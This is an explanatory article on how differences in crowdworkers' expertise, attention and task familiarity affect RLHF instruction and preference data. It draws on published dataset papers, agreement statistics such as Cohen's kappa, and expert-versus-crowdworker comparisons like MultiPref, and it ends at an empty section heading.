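# Differences among the crowdworkers who produce instruction-tuning and preference data: expertise, attention and task familiarity

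## How paid workers produce instruction and preference data

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict the next word in a vast body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any document, including false or abusive ones. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on data that people make for the purpose. Some of this is instruction-tuning data, which pairs prompts with written answers, called demonstrations, that the model learns to imitate. They also use preference data, for which people compare two or more machine answers to the same prompt and mark which is better.

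Crowdworkers produce much of the instruction and preference data. Companies recruit them through online platforms or labelling vendors and pay them to write or judge training data. They differ in what they know, how carefully they read and how well they know the job, and these differences aren't visible in a finished label.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI used such workers to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The models are long out of date, but the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is still in use. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls it the dominant way of fitting models to human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats InstructGPT's sequence of steps as the standard framework, alongside newer methods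 that replace some human judgments with those of other AI models.

### One prompt, from written answer to reward model

Suppose a parent asks how much of a common painkiller a child of a certain weight can take. A worker writes the answer that a good assistant would give, which is called a demonstration. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI to write such demonstrations and to work on the later steps. They gave the contractors written instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and asked them to infer what the user wanted and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 training prompts, most of which the contractors had also written. The developers then trained the model to reproduce these answers, so in the painkiller example it would learn to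 give whatever dose the worker wrote.

Next, the model produces several answers and a worker compares them. In the simplest version, the worker chooses between two answers. Ouyang and colleagues asked workers to rank four to nine answers at a time, then split each ranking into pairs, which gave 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

Liu and colleagues reproduce a pair of responses from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person who asked preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was correct. A worker who had last followed South African politics in 2017, when Zuma was still president, could have chosen the other answer in good faith.

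Developers then fit a reward model to many thousands of such choices. A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects scores to choices:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the chance that a person prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if A scores two points higher. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score for the same prompt. To fit the reward model, the developers adjust its parameters to raise the probability that the formula assigns to each choice the workers made.

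The formula for training on preference data has a term for each answer but doesn't account for who chose between them, so the same choice on the same pair produces the same adjustment to the model whether a pharmacist or a bored student made it.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this step. The reward model's scores replace the workers' judgements, on prompts the workers never saw. Direct preference optimization, an increasingly popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it needs the same human choices.

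### Expertise, attention and task familiarity

An item is one unit of work, such as a prompt with two answers to compare. *Expertise* is knowledge of an item's subject that helps a worker judge or answer it correctly. *Attention* is the care a worker gives an item, regardless of expertise. *Task familiarity* is experience with the guidelines, the interface and the kind of item, gained through training or practice.

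The painkiller question shows why these need separate names. Suppose the model produces a long answer and a short one. The long answer is friendly and thorough. It explains how to measure the liquid, how long to wait between doses and which symptoms need a doctor, but the maximum dose it gives is somewhat too high. The short answer gives the right dose and little else.

Which answer should win depends on the guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues' guidelines for their final evaluations ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. They made an exception for answers that were much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not in high-stakes domains such as medical advice, so the short answer should win.

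A careful layperson reads both answers twice and follows the guidelines, but picks the long answer because nothing in the text shows that its figure is wrong. A hurried doctor would have caught the error if she had read the figure, but she sees that one answer is fuller and clicks on it. A careful doctor on his first day catches the error, but judges from experience that the excess is unlikely to hurt a healthy child and that the long answer's useful content outweighs it. That may be a reasonable clinical view, but he has not yet learned that the guidelines do not allow this trade-off on medical subjects.

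All three workers submit the same wrong label, but preventing each error would have taken something different. Concentrating harder would have helped the layperson only if she had used the time to look up the dose, so attention can make up for a little missing expertise. The hurried doctor already had the medical knowledge and needed to pay more attention. The newcomer needs someone to correct him, and then some practice.

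Ouyang and colleagues gave workers a general instruction to skip any evaluation they lacked the expertise for. The paper notes that workers sometimes used a translation service to evaluate simple instructions in languages they did not speak. The rule relies on workers noticing when they lack expertise. That is easy when the text is in a language they do not speak, but a layperson can read a wrong dose without realizing they have missed an error.

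The newcomer's mistake also differs in kind from the layperson's, since his choice was wrong only under a particular rule. While collecting training data, the same OpenAI team told workers to put helpfulness above truth and harmlessness, and under that instruction his choice might well have been right. Coyne argues that workers sometimes supply evidence about a fact, in which case it matters whether they have the knowledge or credentials to judge it. At other times they extend the designers' own preferences to cases the designers have no time to decide, and the designers can simply overrule them. The painkiller item involves both roles, because whether the dose is right is a question of fact, while how much a wrong dose should count against an otherwise good answer is the designers' decision. Coyne adds a third possibility, that workers have a say because they represent the public. A pharmacist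 has no special standing on an item that is only about which tone people like better.

### Writing an answer and judging one

Differences among workers affect instruction data and preference data in different ways. In instruction data, one worker usually writes each answer. Ouyang and colleagues list 12,845 prompts written by contractors and 1,533 from customers, each set with an equal number of demonstrations, which implies one written answer per prompt. If the worker gets a drug dose wrong, the dataset has no other answer to that prompt that could expose the error.

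Collecting more answers would only partly solve this. Two competent people who answer the parent's question will write different texts without either being wrong, and those texts can't be averaged. A developer can ask another worker to check or rate a demonstration, but that check is itself a judging task. The screening test for InstructGPT assessed writing and judging differently. The researchers graded applicants' written answers on a scale from 1 to 7, while for rankings they measured how often an applicant agreed with the researchers' own choices.

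Any number of workers can compare the same two answers, and because they choose from a few fixed labels, it is easy to count how many chose each. Developers can then combine the labels, for example by majority vote, which counts every vote equally and gives an item the label that most of its workers chose. They can also collect only one label per comparison, as happened for most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT, for cost reasons.

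When one worker ranks nine answers, the resulting 36 pairs all reflect that worker's knowledge and state of mind that day, so a large number of pairs can hide how few independent judgments a dataset contains. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs from the same prompt were so strongly correlated that shuffling all the pairs together as separate examples made the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data. It learned the particular examples too closely to do well on new ones. They switched to processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

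Writing answers and comparing them also make different demands on workers. Liu and colleagues observe that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as politeness or creativity are hard to capture in a single "correct" response. This is a large part of why researchers collect preferences. But judging does not necessarily require less knowledge than writing. A writer who is unsure of a dose can leave it out and refer the parent to a pharmacist, while a judge has to assess whatever the model has claimed.

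### What agreement measures

Researchers can check workers against one another by having more than one judge the same items. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that two workers label the same way. In the InstructGPT project it was about 73%.

Two workers can have a high raw percentage of agreement without reading anything. Ouyang and colleagues asked workers several questions about each answer, including a yes-or-no question about whether it gave harmful advice. Suppose two workers check the same 100 answers. Both say "no" to 75 and "yes" to 5, and they split on the other 20, ten each way, so they agree on 80%. But each of them said "no" 85 times. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have said "no" to about 72% of the answers (0.85 × 0.85) and "yes" to about 2% (0.15 × 0.15), so chance alone would produce 74.5% agreement.

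Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that the workers reached beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have reached beyond chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If harmful and harmless answers had been equally common, the same 80% agreement would have given a much higher kappa.

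| 100 answers, two workers | Both "no" | Both "yes" | Split | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" is the common label | 75 | 5 | 20 | 80% | 74.5% | 0.22 |
| Both labels equally common | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |

Real data show the same effect. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, compared two veterinary eye specialists' judgments of whether 60 dogs were fit to breed. On the left eyes the two agreed in 53 cases, or 88%, yet kappa was only 0.18, because nearly every dog passed. When the researchers rebalanced the passes and failures by hand without changing the number of disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give a more extreme case in which one label fits 95%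 of items. Chance then produces 90.5% agreement, so two workers who agree on 90% have done slightly worse than chance.

Workers can have a low kappa without guessing. If most answers are harmless, two attentive workers will both say so most of the time, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* objects that kappa does not account for agreement that comes from this kind of competence. Correcting for chance matters less when workers compare two answers. If developers shuffle the order of the answers and leave out ties, each position wins about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50% and 73% raw agreement gives a kappa of about 0.46. For items with more than two workers or missing labels, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which makes a similar correction but is calculated from disagreements.

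None of these figures measures correctness. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers of an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. The layperson and the two doctors all favour the excessive dose of the painkiller, so a majority vote among them would favour it too.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. It can come from unclear instructions or too little training, as James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus*, but also from questions on which people legitimately differ. When workers are there to represent the range of public opinion, Coyne sees no reason to expect much agreement. OpenAI reported that workers who had passed its screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. This gap alone doesn't show which group chose the better answers.

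## Who the workers are: dataset papers and workers' own accounts

Much of what outsiders know about these workers comes from the papers that developers write and publish with their datasets. These papers tend to give more detail on how the developers found and checked workers than on what the workers knew.

### Contractors, employees and volunteers

Before InstructGPT, OpenAI used the same method on a narrower task. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired workers to compare short summaries of Reddit posts. New workers began with paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some items they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the workers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, 10 to 20% of each worker's items still came from a shared pool so that the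 team could compare workers.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a much looser procedure. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 80% of the data came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and that the company also hired through Upwork. The workers held open-ended conversations with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two.

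A third approach is to have a vendor recruit the workers. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) considered Mechanical Turk and Upwork for *Safe RLHF*, a Peking University project, but chose a local labelling company because they wanted legal agreements, face-to-face meetings and closer oversight. The company's own quality team reviewed every finished batch before the researchers saw it. Nvidia similarly relied on Scale AI for *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset in which workers rate answers on several qualities.

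Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, needed a far larger group because they wanted to capture how preferences differ between and within countries. They recruited thousands of people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to build Meta's Community Alignment dataset. In Coyne's terms, these workers have a say because they represent the public.

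Some datasets come from people who did not take the work as a labelling job. In 2023 the software company Databricks asked its employees to write an instruction-tuning dataset for its model Dolly and, according to Search Engine Journal, ran a contest to encourage them. According to the dataset's description, in a copy on the hosting site DagsHub, employees were told not to take information from any website except Wikipedia. Köpf and colleagues (2023) relied on volunteers for *OpenAssistant Conversations* and kept in touch with them through the chat platform Discord.

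| Dataset | Workers | Selection and checks | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | Contractors from Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge | Paid training; a threshold for speed and agreement; dismissal of the lowest performers | Hourly wage; workers matched researchers on about 73% of training comparisons |
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Screening test on sensitive content, ranking and writing | Workers matched one another 72.6% of the time |
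| Helpful and harmless data, Bai and colleagues | US workers from Mechanical Turk, others from Upwork | Spot checks of conversations; a few bans | About 20 people produced 80% of the data; workers matched researchers about 63% of the time |
| Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues | 70 of about 200 candidates, through a vendor | 90% accuracy on a test; review by the vendor, then by researchers | $7.02 to $9.09 an hour; workers matched one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety |
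| Dolly, DagsHub copy | Thousands of Databricks employees | Open to staff | More than 15,000 prompts with answers |
| OpenAssistant, Köpf and colleagues | Volunteers | People chose to take part | 270 answers to a survey of contributors |
| *HelpSteer* | About 200 US workers through Scale AI | Training course with a test on 35 answers | At least two human reviews of each rating |
| Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 people in five countries | Training, attention tests, audits of written explanations | $28 to $90 an hour; median of 67 comparisons per worker |

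The amount of work per person varies widely. Bai and colleagues list about 162,000 comparisons. If their 20 most prolific workers produced 80% of these, each made around 6,500 choices, or 4% of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues count 115 workers in Anthropic's released data, so the other 95 would have made a few hundred choices each. InstructGPT falls in between, with rankings collected for about 51,000 prompts, or roughly 1,300 per worker if all 40 shared the job equally.

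These differences affect how much one person's habits matter. If one of Anthropic's 20 busiest workers always preferred the longer reply, that habit alone would have affected thousands of labels. The same habit in a typical Community Alignment worker would affect 67 labels out of 233,319, and would matter only if many others shared it. Concentrating the work also has an advantage, because a person who has made 6,500 choices has had far more practice than one who has made 67.

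The Databricks employees wrote about three records each, so one person's mistakes could affect only a small part of the dataset, but having thousands of contributors does not fix a gap in knowledge that nearly all of them share. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), the company's chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, described them as close to 5,000 mostly male employees of a tech company, with very few doctors or musicians. An employee who answered the parent's question about painkillers would probably have had no medical training, and under the rules could have looked up the dose only on Wikipedia.

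### Screening by test or by conversation

OpenAI and Anthropic were both training general assistants in 2022, but they selected workers differently. In the screening test that Ouyang and colleagues used at OpenAI, applicants ranked answers, replied to delicate prompts, and flagged toxic, sexual, political or other sensitive text. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used these lists to help assemble a team that together covered many groups.

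The researchers aimed for 75% agreement with their own labels on flagging and ranking, and an average writing score of 6 out of 7. They treated these numbers as soft cutoffs and made the final choice by judgment. They tested workers because InstructGPT had to handle whatever customers typed, including controversial subjects, whereas earlier projects had mostly dealt with summaries. The team wanted people who would notice harmful answers and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups.

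A test of this kind selects people who judge as the researchers do. That makes sense if the workers' job is to apply the designers' preferences, but the test is much less useful for finding people who know things the researchers don't. Knowing the right dose of a painkiller would have helped a pharmacist on the test only if an item required it and the researchers had the right answer themselves.

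Bai and colleagues invited US-based Mechanical Turk workers with the site's "master" qualification, which Amazon gives to people with a strong record, and let them start. They then reviewed the roughly 20 people producing most of the data, judging them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They did not test for agreement. Those who did well became "select" workers, whom the team kept on for the rest of the research. The team banned only a few people, for very low-quality data.

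They gave two reasons. First, they conjectured that people who write well and have interesting conversations with a model also judge its replies better. Reading someone's conversations is quicker than checking their choices, because checking a choice means making it again. Second, they hoped that a large, diverse dataset would be about as cost-effective as a smaller one that they had validated and filtered more intensively.

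The conjecture is plausible for attention, since someone who asks good follow-up questions has evidently read the replies. It is weaker for expertise, because a person can hold a lively conversation about Roman history without being able to tell which reply has the dates right. Bai and colleagues found that workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Any worker with time to click the links could have noticed this without special knowledge. But the team had not expected workers to do much fact-checking, so the preference for these replies reflects the design of the task as well as the workers' care.

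The researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 items, and the two matched only about 63% of the time. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, workers matched researchers 77% of the time on the summaries the researchers had judged most often. If chance agreement is 50%, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.26 and 0.54.

OpenAI's stricter selection does not explain the whole gap. Comparing two summaries of a Reddit post is a narrower task than comparing replies in an open-ended conversation. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their 320 items were a poor sample, because their reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set. Most importantly, OpenAI trained its summary workers to apply the researchers' criteria, whereas Anthropic largely left workers to decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. An Anthropic worker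 who disagreed with the researchers had therefore not necessarily made a mistake.

OpenAI's data offer some support for Anthropic's reluctance to filter. Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out the workers who agreed with them least, and the reward model did not improve. They also found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including. However, these workers had already passed the training and the threshold for agreement. Removing the weakest of them is a much milder step than screening an open pool, so the experiment can't show whether the original screening was worth the effort.

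Anthropic did screen in one respect, by restricting Mechanical Turk to experienced American workers. The team had tried the site's general and international workers and found their data considerably worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. It is therefore unclear whether these workers had trouble with English, took less care or had less practice.

### What the agreement figures mix together

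Stiennon and colleagues come closest to publishing a range for individual workers. Agreement with the researchers ran from about 65% for the least proficient workers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient workers on the easiest. The researchers also agreed with one another more often on the easiest comparisons (about 80%) than on the hardest (about 65%). Difficulty alone could therefore account for much of the 20-point spread, and the range does not measure how far two workers would differ on the same summaries.

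The researchers' judgments were an imperfect standard too. On the summaries where workers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, with a margin of error of about four points. Their agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons first, but their judgments were then no longer independent.

Changing the question can also change how often workers agree. Dai and colleagues normally had workers judge helpfulness and safety separately. When they asked for a single overall preference for comparison, agreement between workers fell to 61.65%, from 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Two careful workers could agree that a detailed answer about a dangerous stunt is more helpful than a polite refusal but less safe, yet disagree about which is better overall because they give safety different weight. To a developer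 who saw only the overall preferences, this disagreement would look like carelessness.

Two agreement figures in the Safe RLHF paper also appear to conflict. The researchers accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they sampled, yet the workers agreed with one another less than 70% of the time. If two people each match the same answer key on 90% of two-way choices, they must match each other on at least 80%, because they can differ only where one of them departs from the key. One explanation is that the researchers approved any label they found reasonable, including on close calls where they would also have approved the opposite label. The paper's term for the 90% figure, "approval rate", fits this explanation. If so, the 90% threshold is a check against clear mistakes and does not show that 90% of the labels have only one defensible answer.

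Dai and colleagues chose not to require more than 90% agreement because they thought full agreement was unrealistic and too expensive. They also worried that insisting on it would introduce the researchers' own biases into the data.

### What workers reported about the job

Developers have sometimes asked workers about their experience. Ouyang and colleagues sent their contractors a voluntary survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. Overall, respondents enjoyed the task, thought the pay was fair and valued the contact with the researchers, though some found the work repetitive. Köpf and colleagues posted a survey on OpenAssistant's Discord channel and received 270 responses. Over 95% of respondents were glad they had contributed.

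Both surveys probably make the work look better than it was. The OpenAI respondents had passed a selective test and were answering a questionnaire from the company that hired them. Köpf and colleagues warned that their method favoured people who were active on Discord around the time of the announcement, and that active contributors were more likely to respond. A volunteer who found the work confusing and left after an hour would probably never have seen the form. Someone other than the developer, such as a union or a journalist, usually has to seek out people who quit or lost their place on a project.

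Developers describe some working conditions that could affect the data. Stiennon and colleagues chose which workers to keep partly by their speed, which gave workers a reason to spend less time on hard items. Ouyang and colleagues revised their instructions during the project and corrected confusing or inconsistent parts, so workers who had learned the early rules might have had to relearn some of them. In early versions of Anthropic's harmlessness task, workers had to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then choose its least harmful reply. Bai and colleagues noticed that this confused some workers and often led to errors in the data.

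Pay can affect attention too. A worker who earns a fixed sum per item loses money by stopping to check a drug dose, while an hourly worker does not, at least if managers don't count items. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour, however many comparisons a worker finished. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour instead of by the task, but workers on Mechanical Turk produced data much faster.

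Anthropic invited its selected workers to a Slack channel, partly to make sure they were being paid fairly. Workers reported there that some of the newer models took longer to reply, which reduced their earnings, and Anthropic raised the rate. Safe RLHF includes no comparable account from workers. Dai and colleagues estimate from the vendor contract that workers earned an average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, about two to two and a half times the local average. The description of eight-hour days, free weekends and regular meetings to relieve stress also comes from the researchers, not the workers.

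Even independent and detailed testimony would describe working conditions, but not how often workers chose the wrong answer. A worker's report of having two minutes for a ten-minute item is a good reason to doubt the labels. To measure the error rate, researchers would need to compare the labels with answers established another way.

### Paying for education

Some labelling tasks now require judgments that workers can't make just by reading carefully. Under the guidelines of *HelpSteer2* (2024), workers score each answer's correctness from 0 to 4. An answer earns a 4 only if it contains nothing false or misleading and leaves out no necessary detail. If it mixes correct and incorrect information, it gets a 2. A worker who didn't notice the excessive dose in a thorough answer about painkillers could give it a 4 in good faith, when it should get a 2.

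One response is to hire people who are more likely to notice. Zhang and colleagues set workers' hourly rates by country and level of education, from $28 to $90. This range, which comes from the employer, combines both factors, so it doesn't show how much a degree added to pay in any one country. Still, by 2026 at least one large project was basing pay partly on education, even though its main aim was to represent a broad public.

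A degree is only a rough guide to expertise. Of the 21 workers who answered Stiennon and colleagues' voluntary survey, about 85% had at least an undergraduate degree and one had a doctorate. The survey recorded their highest level of education but not the subject they studied. The subject hardly matters for Reddit summaries, because everything a worker needs is in the post, but for a question about drug doses, a nursing diploma would be more useful than a doctorate in history. Specialist knowledge can improve a label only if the developer sends the item to the right specialist, and a list of workers' qualifications does not show whether that happened.

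Information about the workers is hardest to find for the companies that build the most capable models. The OpenAI and Anthropic papers are unusually detailed, but they describe small workforces from 2020 to 2022 and models that both companies have long since replaced. They don't show how many people now judge answers for either company, how much of the work goes to specialists, or whether a few prolific workers still produce most of the labels. Someone who asks a current chatbot about a child's painkiller can't learn from these papers whether a pharmacist or a history graduate judged the answers it was trained on.

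## Experts and non-experts judging the same items

Researchers can find out what expertise adds to a label by giving experts and non-experts the same items and comparing their answers. They did this long before chatbots were trained on human preferences, and the early results were encouraging for people who wanted cheap labels.

### Four non-experts for one expert

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) paid Mechanical Turk workers to repeat five language tasks that experts had already labelled, with ten workers per item. In the task they studied most closely, workers rated 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and also rated how positive or negative each headline was overall. The 7,000 ratings cost two dollars in total.

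Six experts had rated the same headlines. Snow and colleagues calculated the correlation between one person's ratings and the experts' average. A correlation is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over the six emotions, the correlation was 0.58 for a single expert (compared with the other five) and 0.42 for a single non-expert. However, the averaged ratings of four non-experts were enough, on average, to match one expert. The number needed was two for anger, disgust and sadness, seven for joy and nine for surprise. For fear, even ten non-experts fell slightly short.

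Averaging helps when workers err in different directions. If one worker rates a headline as sadder than the experts do and another rates it as less sad, the average is closer to the experts' rating. Averaging can't remove an error that most workers share.

On another task, workers chose which of three meanings the word "president" had in a passage. The majority of ten workers differed from the experts' label on only one of 177 examples. The experts had marked a sentence about the Egyptian president as referring to the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers correctly disagreed. Workers did slightly worse at deciding whether one sentence followed from another. Their majority matched the experts' label 89.7% of the time, while experts had agreed with one another on 91% and 96% of the items in two parts of the dataset.

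Snow and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that non-experts could learn easily. Anyone who reads English can usually tell from the passage whether it refers to a head of state or a company president. But a layperson cannot tell from the two answers about a child's painkiller which dose is right.

### MultiPref's two kinds of worker

MultiPref, a preference dataset that Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, allows a similar comparison for the kind of data that trains chatbots. It contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair, either marking one answer as clearly or slightly better or calling a tie.

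According to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), MultiPref's workers came from the online platform Prolific, and the dataset's creators used information about their education, such as whether they had a bachelor's or graduate degree, to decide who was an expert. By this account, "expert" status in MultiPref depends largely on education, which doesn't show that someone judges this kind of item correctly.

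Later papers disagree about how many people took part. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give 189 workers, while *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) counts 227. *RE-PO* (2025) also finds 227 in the official training data. For anyone using the released labels, 227 is the safer figure, because *RE-PO* estimates a reliability score for each worker and so depends on the worker identifiers in the data. A total of 227 workers implies about 184 labels per person.

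The design lets researchers compare two worker pools (groups recruited by different criteria) on the same items. Miranda and colleagues listed as a key assumption that workers within a pool do not differ, and left the question for later work.

### How often the two pools disagreed

Jha (2026) addressed that question in the preprint *Whose Gold?*. Jha, an independent researcher and the sole author, promises to release the code once a venue accepts the paper.

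Jha found that the two experts on an item disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, which contradicts the assumption that workers in a pool are interchangeable. Because each pool has only two people, a disagreement also leaves no majority. The main analysis therefore uses only the 2,885 items (27.6% of the total) on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers.

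The experts and the crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these items. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the items, or about 265. In the remaining disagreements, one group called a tie and the other chose a winner.

To use the full dataset, Jha had to decide what label to give a pool whose two workers disagreed. The choice had a large effect:

| Label for a pool whose workers split | Pools' labels differ | Pools name opposite winners | Models that change rank |
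|---|---|---|---|
| None: leave the item out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| A tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| A if either chose it, otherwise B | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B if either chose it, otherwise a tie | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A if either chose it, otherwise a tie | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The 9.2% and the 2.5% refer to essentially the same items, about 265, as a share of the 2,885 and of all 10,461 respectively. If any disagreement within a pool counts as a tie, two pools can pick opposite winners only when each is unanimous.

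The 29.8% figure results largely from the rule used to calculate it. If both experts choose answer B and the two crowdworkers split between A and B, the rule records the crowd's label as A. The two groups then appear to prefer opposite answers, even though three of the four workers chose B. This can happen often, because labels for B outnumber labels for A by 1.78 to 1 in the dataset.

Jha also reports that the pools disagreed about as often when the two models were close in quality as when they were far apart. The disagreement rate was 48.1% for the third of items where the models were closest, 50.3% for the middle third and 51.4% for the third where they were furthest apart. But these rates are weak evidence about which items divide experts from crowdworkers, because they average about 50%, which matches only the last rule in the table, which scrambles the ranking and which Jha calls hypothetical.

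Developers often use preference labels to rank models. Experts and crowdworkers put the six models in the same order, but this was partly luck. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed individual models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, and two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates that those two had a 38% chance of swapping ranks. When Jha drew new random samples of the items, at least one model changed rank in 28% of them.

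Jha calculates that switching pools would move at least one model in 86% of ten-model rankings and in nearly all twenty-model rankings over the same range. The calculation assumes that the shifts are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, which can be checked against only six models. The increase with ranking length is still plausible, because fitting more models into the same range narrows the gaps between them and makes swaps more likely.

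A stable ranking is also weak evidence that the individual labels are right. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average of thousands of comparisons, but a reward model learns from each comparison separately. Jha suspects that such a model would inherit the disagreement between pools, though the paper doesn't test this.

### How much disagreement chance would produce

Expertise explains only the part of the 23.6% that exceeds the disagreement between two groups from the same pool. Two groups of experts would also disagree with each other on some items, and so would two groups of crowdworkers.

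Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, set out the reasoning. When workers within each pool disagree a lot, workers from different pools will disagree a lot as well, even if the pools are identical. They therefore calculate a version of kappa for pairs of workers from different pools, and divide it by the agreement inside the pools:

normalized kappa = κ_between / √(κ_pool 1 × κ_pool 2)

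Suppose experts agree with one another at a kappa of 0.30, and so do crowdworkers. If the kappa between an expert and a crowdworker is also 0.30, the normalized figure is 1, and the pools are interchangeable despite their low agreement. If it is 0.18, the normalized figure is 0.6, which would point to a real difference between the pools. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) uses the same standard. When a second group of workers perfectly replicates the first, agreement between the groups equals agreement within each.

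Wong and colleagues note that Snow and colleagues made no such correction. The Snow study compared the average of several non-experts' ratings with one expert's ratings, and an average varies less than one person's ratings, whether or not the raters are experts. An average of four experts would probably have beaten a single expert too.

Jha's paper doesn't compare groups of workers from the same pool, or give the rate at which crowdworkers disagreed with each other. This matters because groups from the same pool can also disagree. Suppose all four workers on every item came from one pool, in which two-thirds prefer one answer, one-sixth prefer the other and one-sixth see a tie. Two workers chosen at random would agree half the time (4/9 + 1/36 + 1/36 = 1/2), as the MultiPref experts did. If we split the four into two pairs and kept only the items on which each pair was unanimous, the pairs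 would still give different labels on about 20% of these items and prefer opposite answers on about 10%.

Real items are not all alike. Suppose instead that half of them divide the pool evenly among the three labels, while on the other half 80% of people favour one answer and the rest split equally between the other answer and a tie. This second case comes closer to the share of MultiPref items on which both pairs were unanimous:

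| | Two workers agree | Both pairs unanimous | Of those: different labels | Of those: opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pool, all items alike | 50% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| One pool, half the items evenly divided | 50% | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| MultiPref, experts against crowdworkers | 50% (experts) | 28% | 24% | 9% |

In both invented cases, ordinary disagreement within a single pool produces most of the gap that Jha found between experts and crowdworkers. The 23.6% figure therefore can't be used as an estimate of the effect of expertise. Expertise may still have made a difference, since other assumptions would give other numbers.

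The released labels could provide a better baseline. Each item has four labels, so a researcher could pair each expert with a different crowdworker and count how often these mixed pairs give different labels. If they differ nearly as often as the original pairs, the distinction between experts and crowdworkers matters little. *GRASP* (2023), a method for comparing groups of workers, similarly checks agreement within and between groups against what would be expected if group membership had no effect. For MultiPref, it would be better to shuffle workers between groups, keeping each worker's labels together, than to shuffle single labels, because one person's habits affect nearly 200 items.

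Jha's second dataset, MT-Bench, offers a rough substitute. It is a set of test questions for chatbots, and its creators and the experts they recruited judged some of the same pairs of answers. On the 246 cases where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and named opposite winners 8.5% of the time. This gap was about as large as the one in MultiPref, even though no ordinary crowdworkers were involved. The sample is small, with only about 21 opposite winners, and the benchmark's creators knew the task far better than the recruited experts did. Still, the result is further reason to doubt that a gap of this size requires a difference in expertise.

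### AI judges and the crowd

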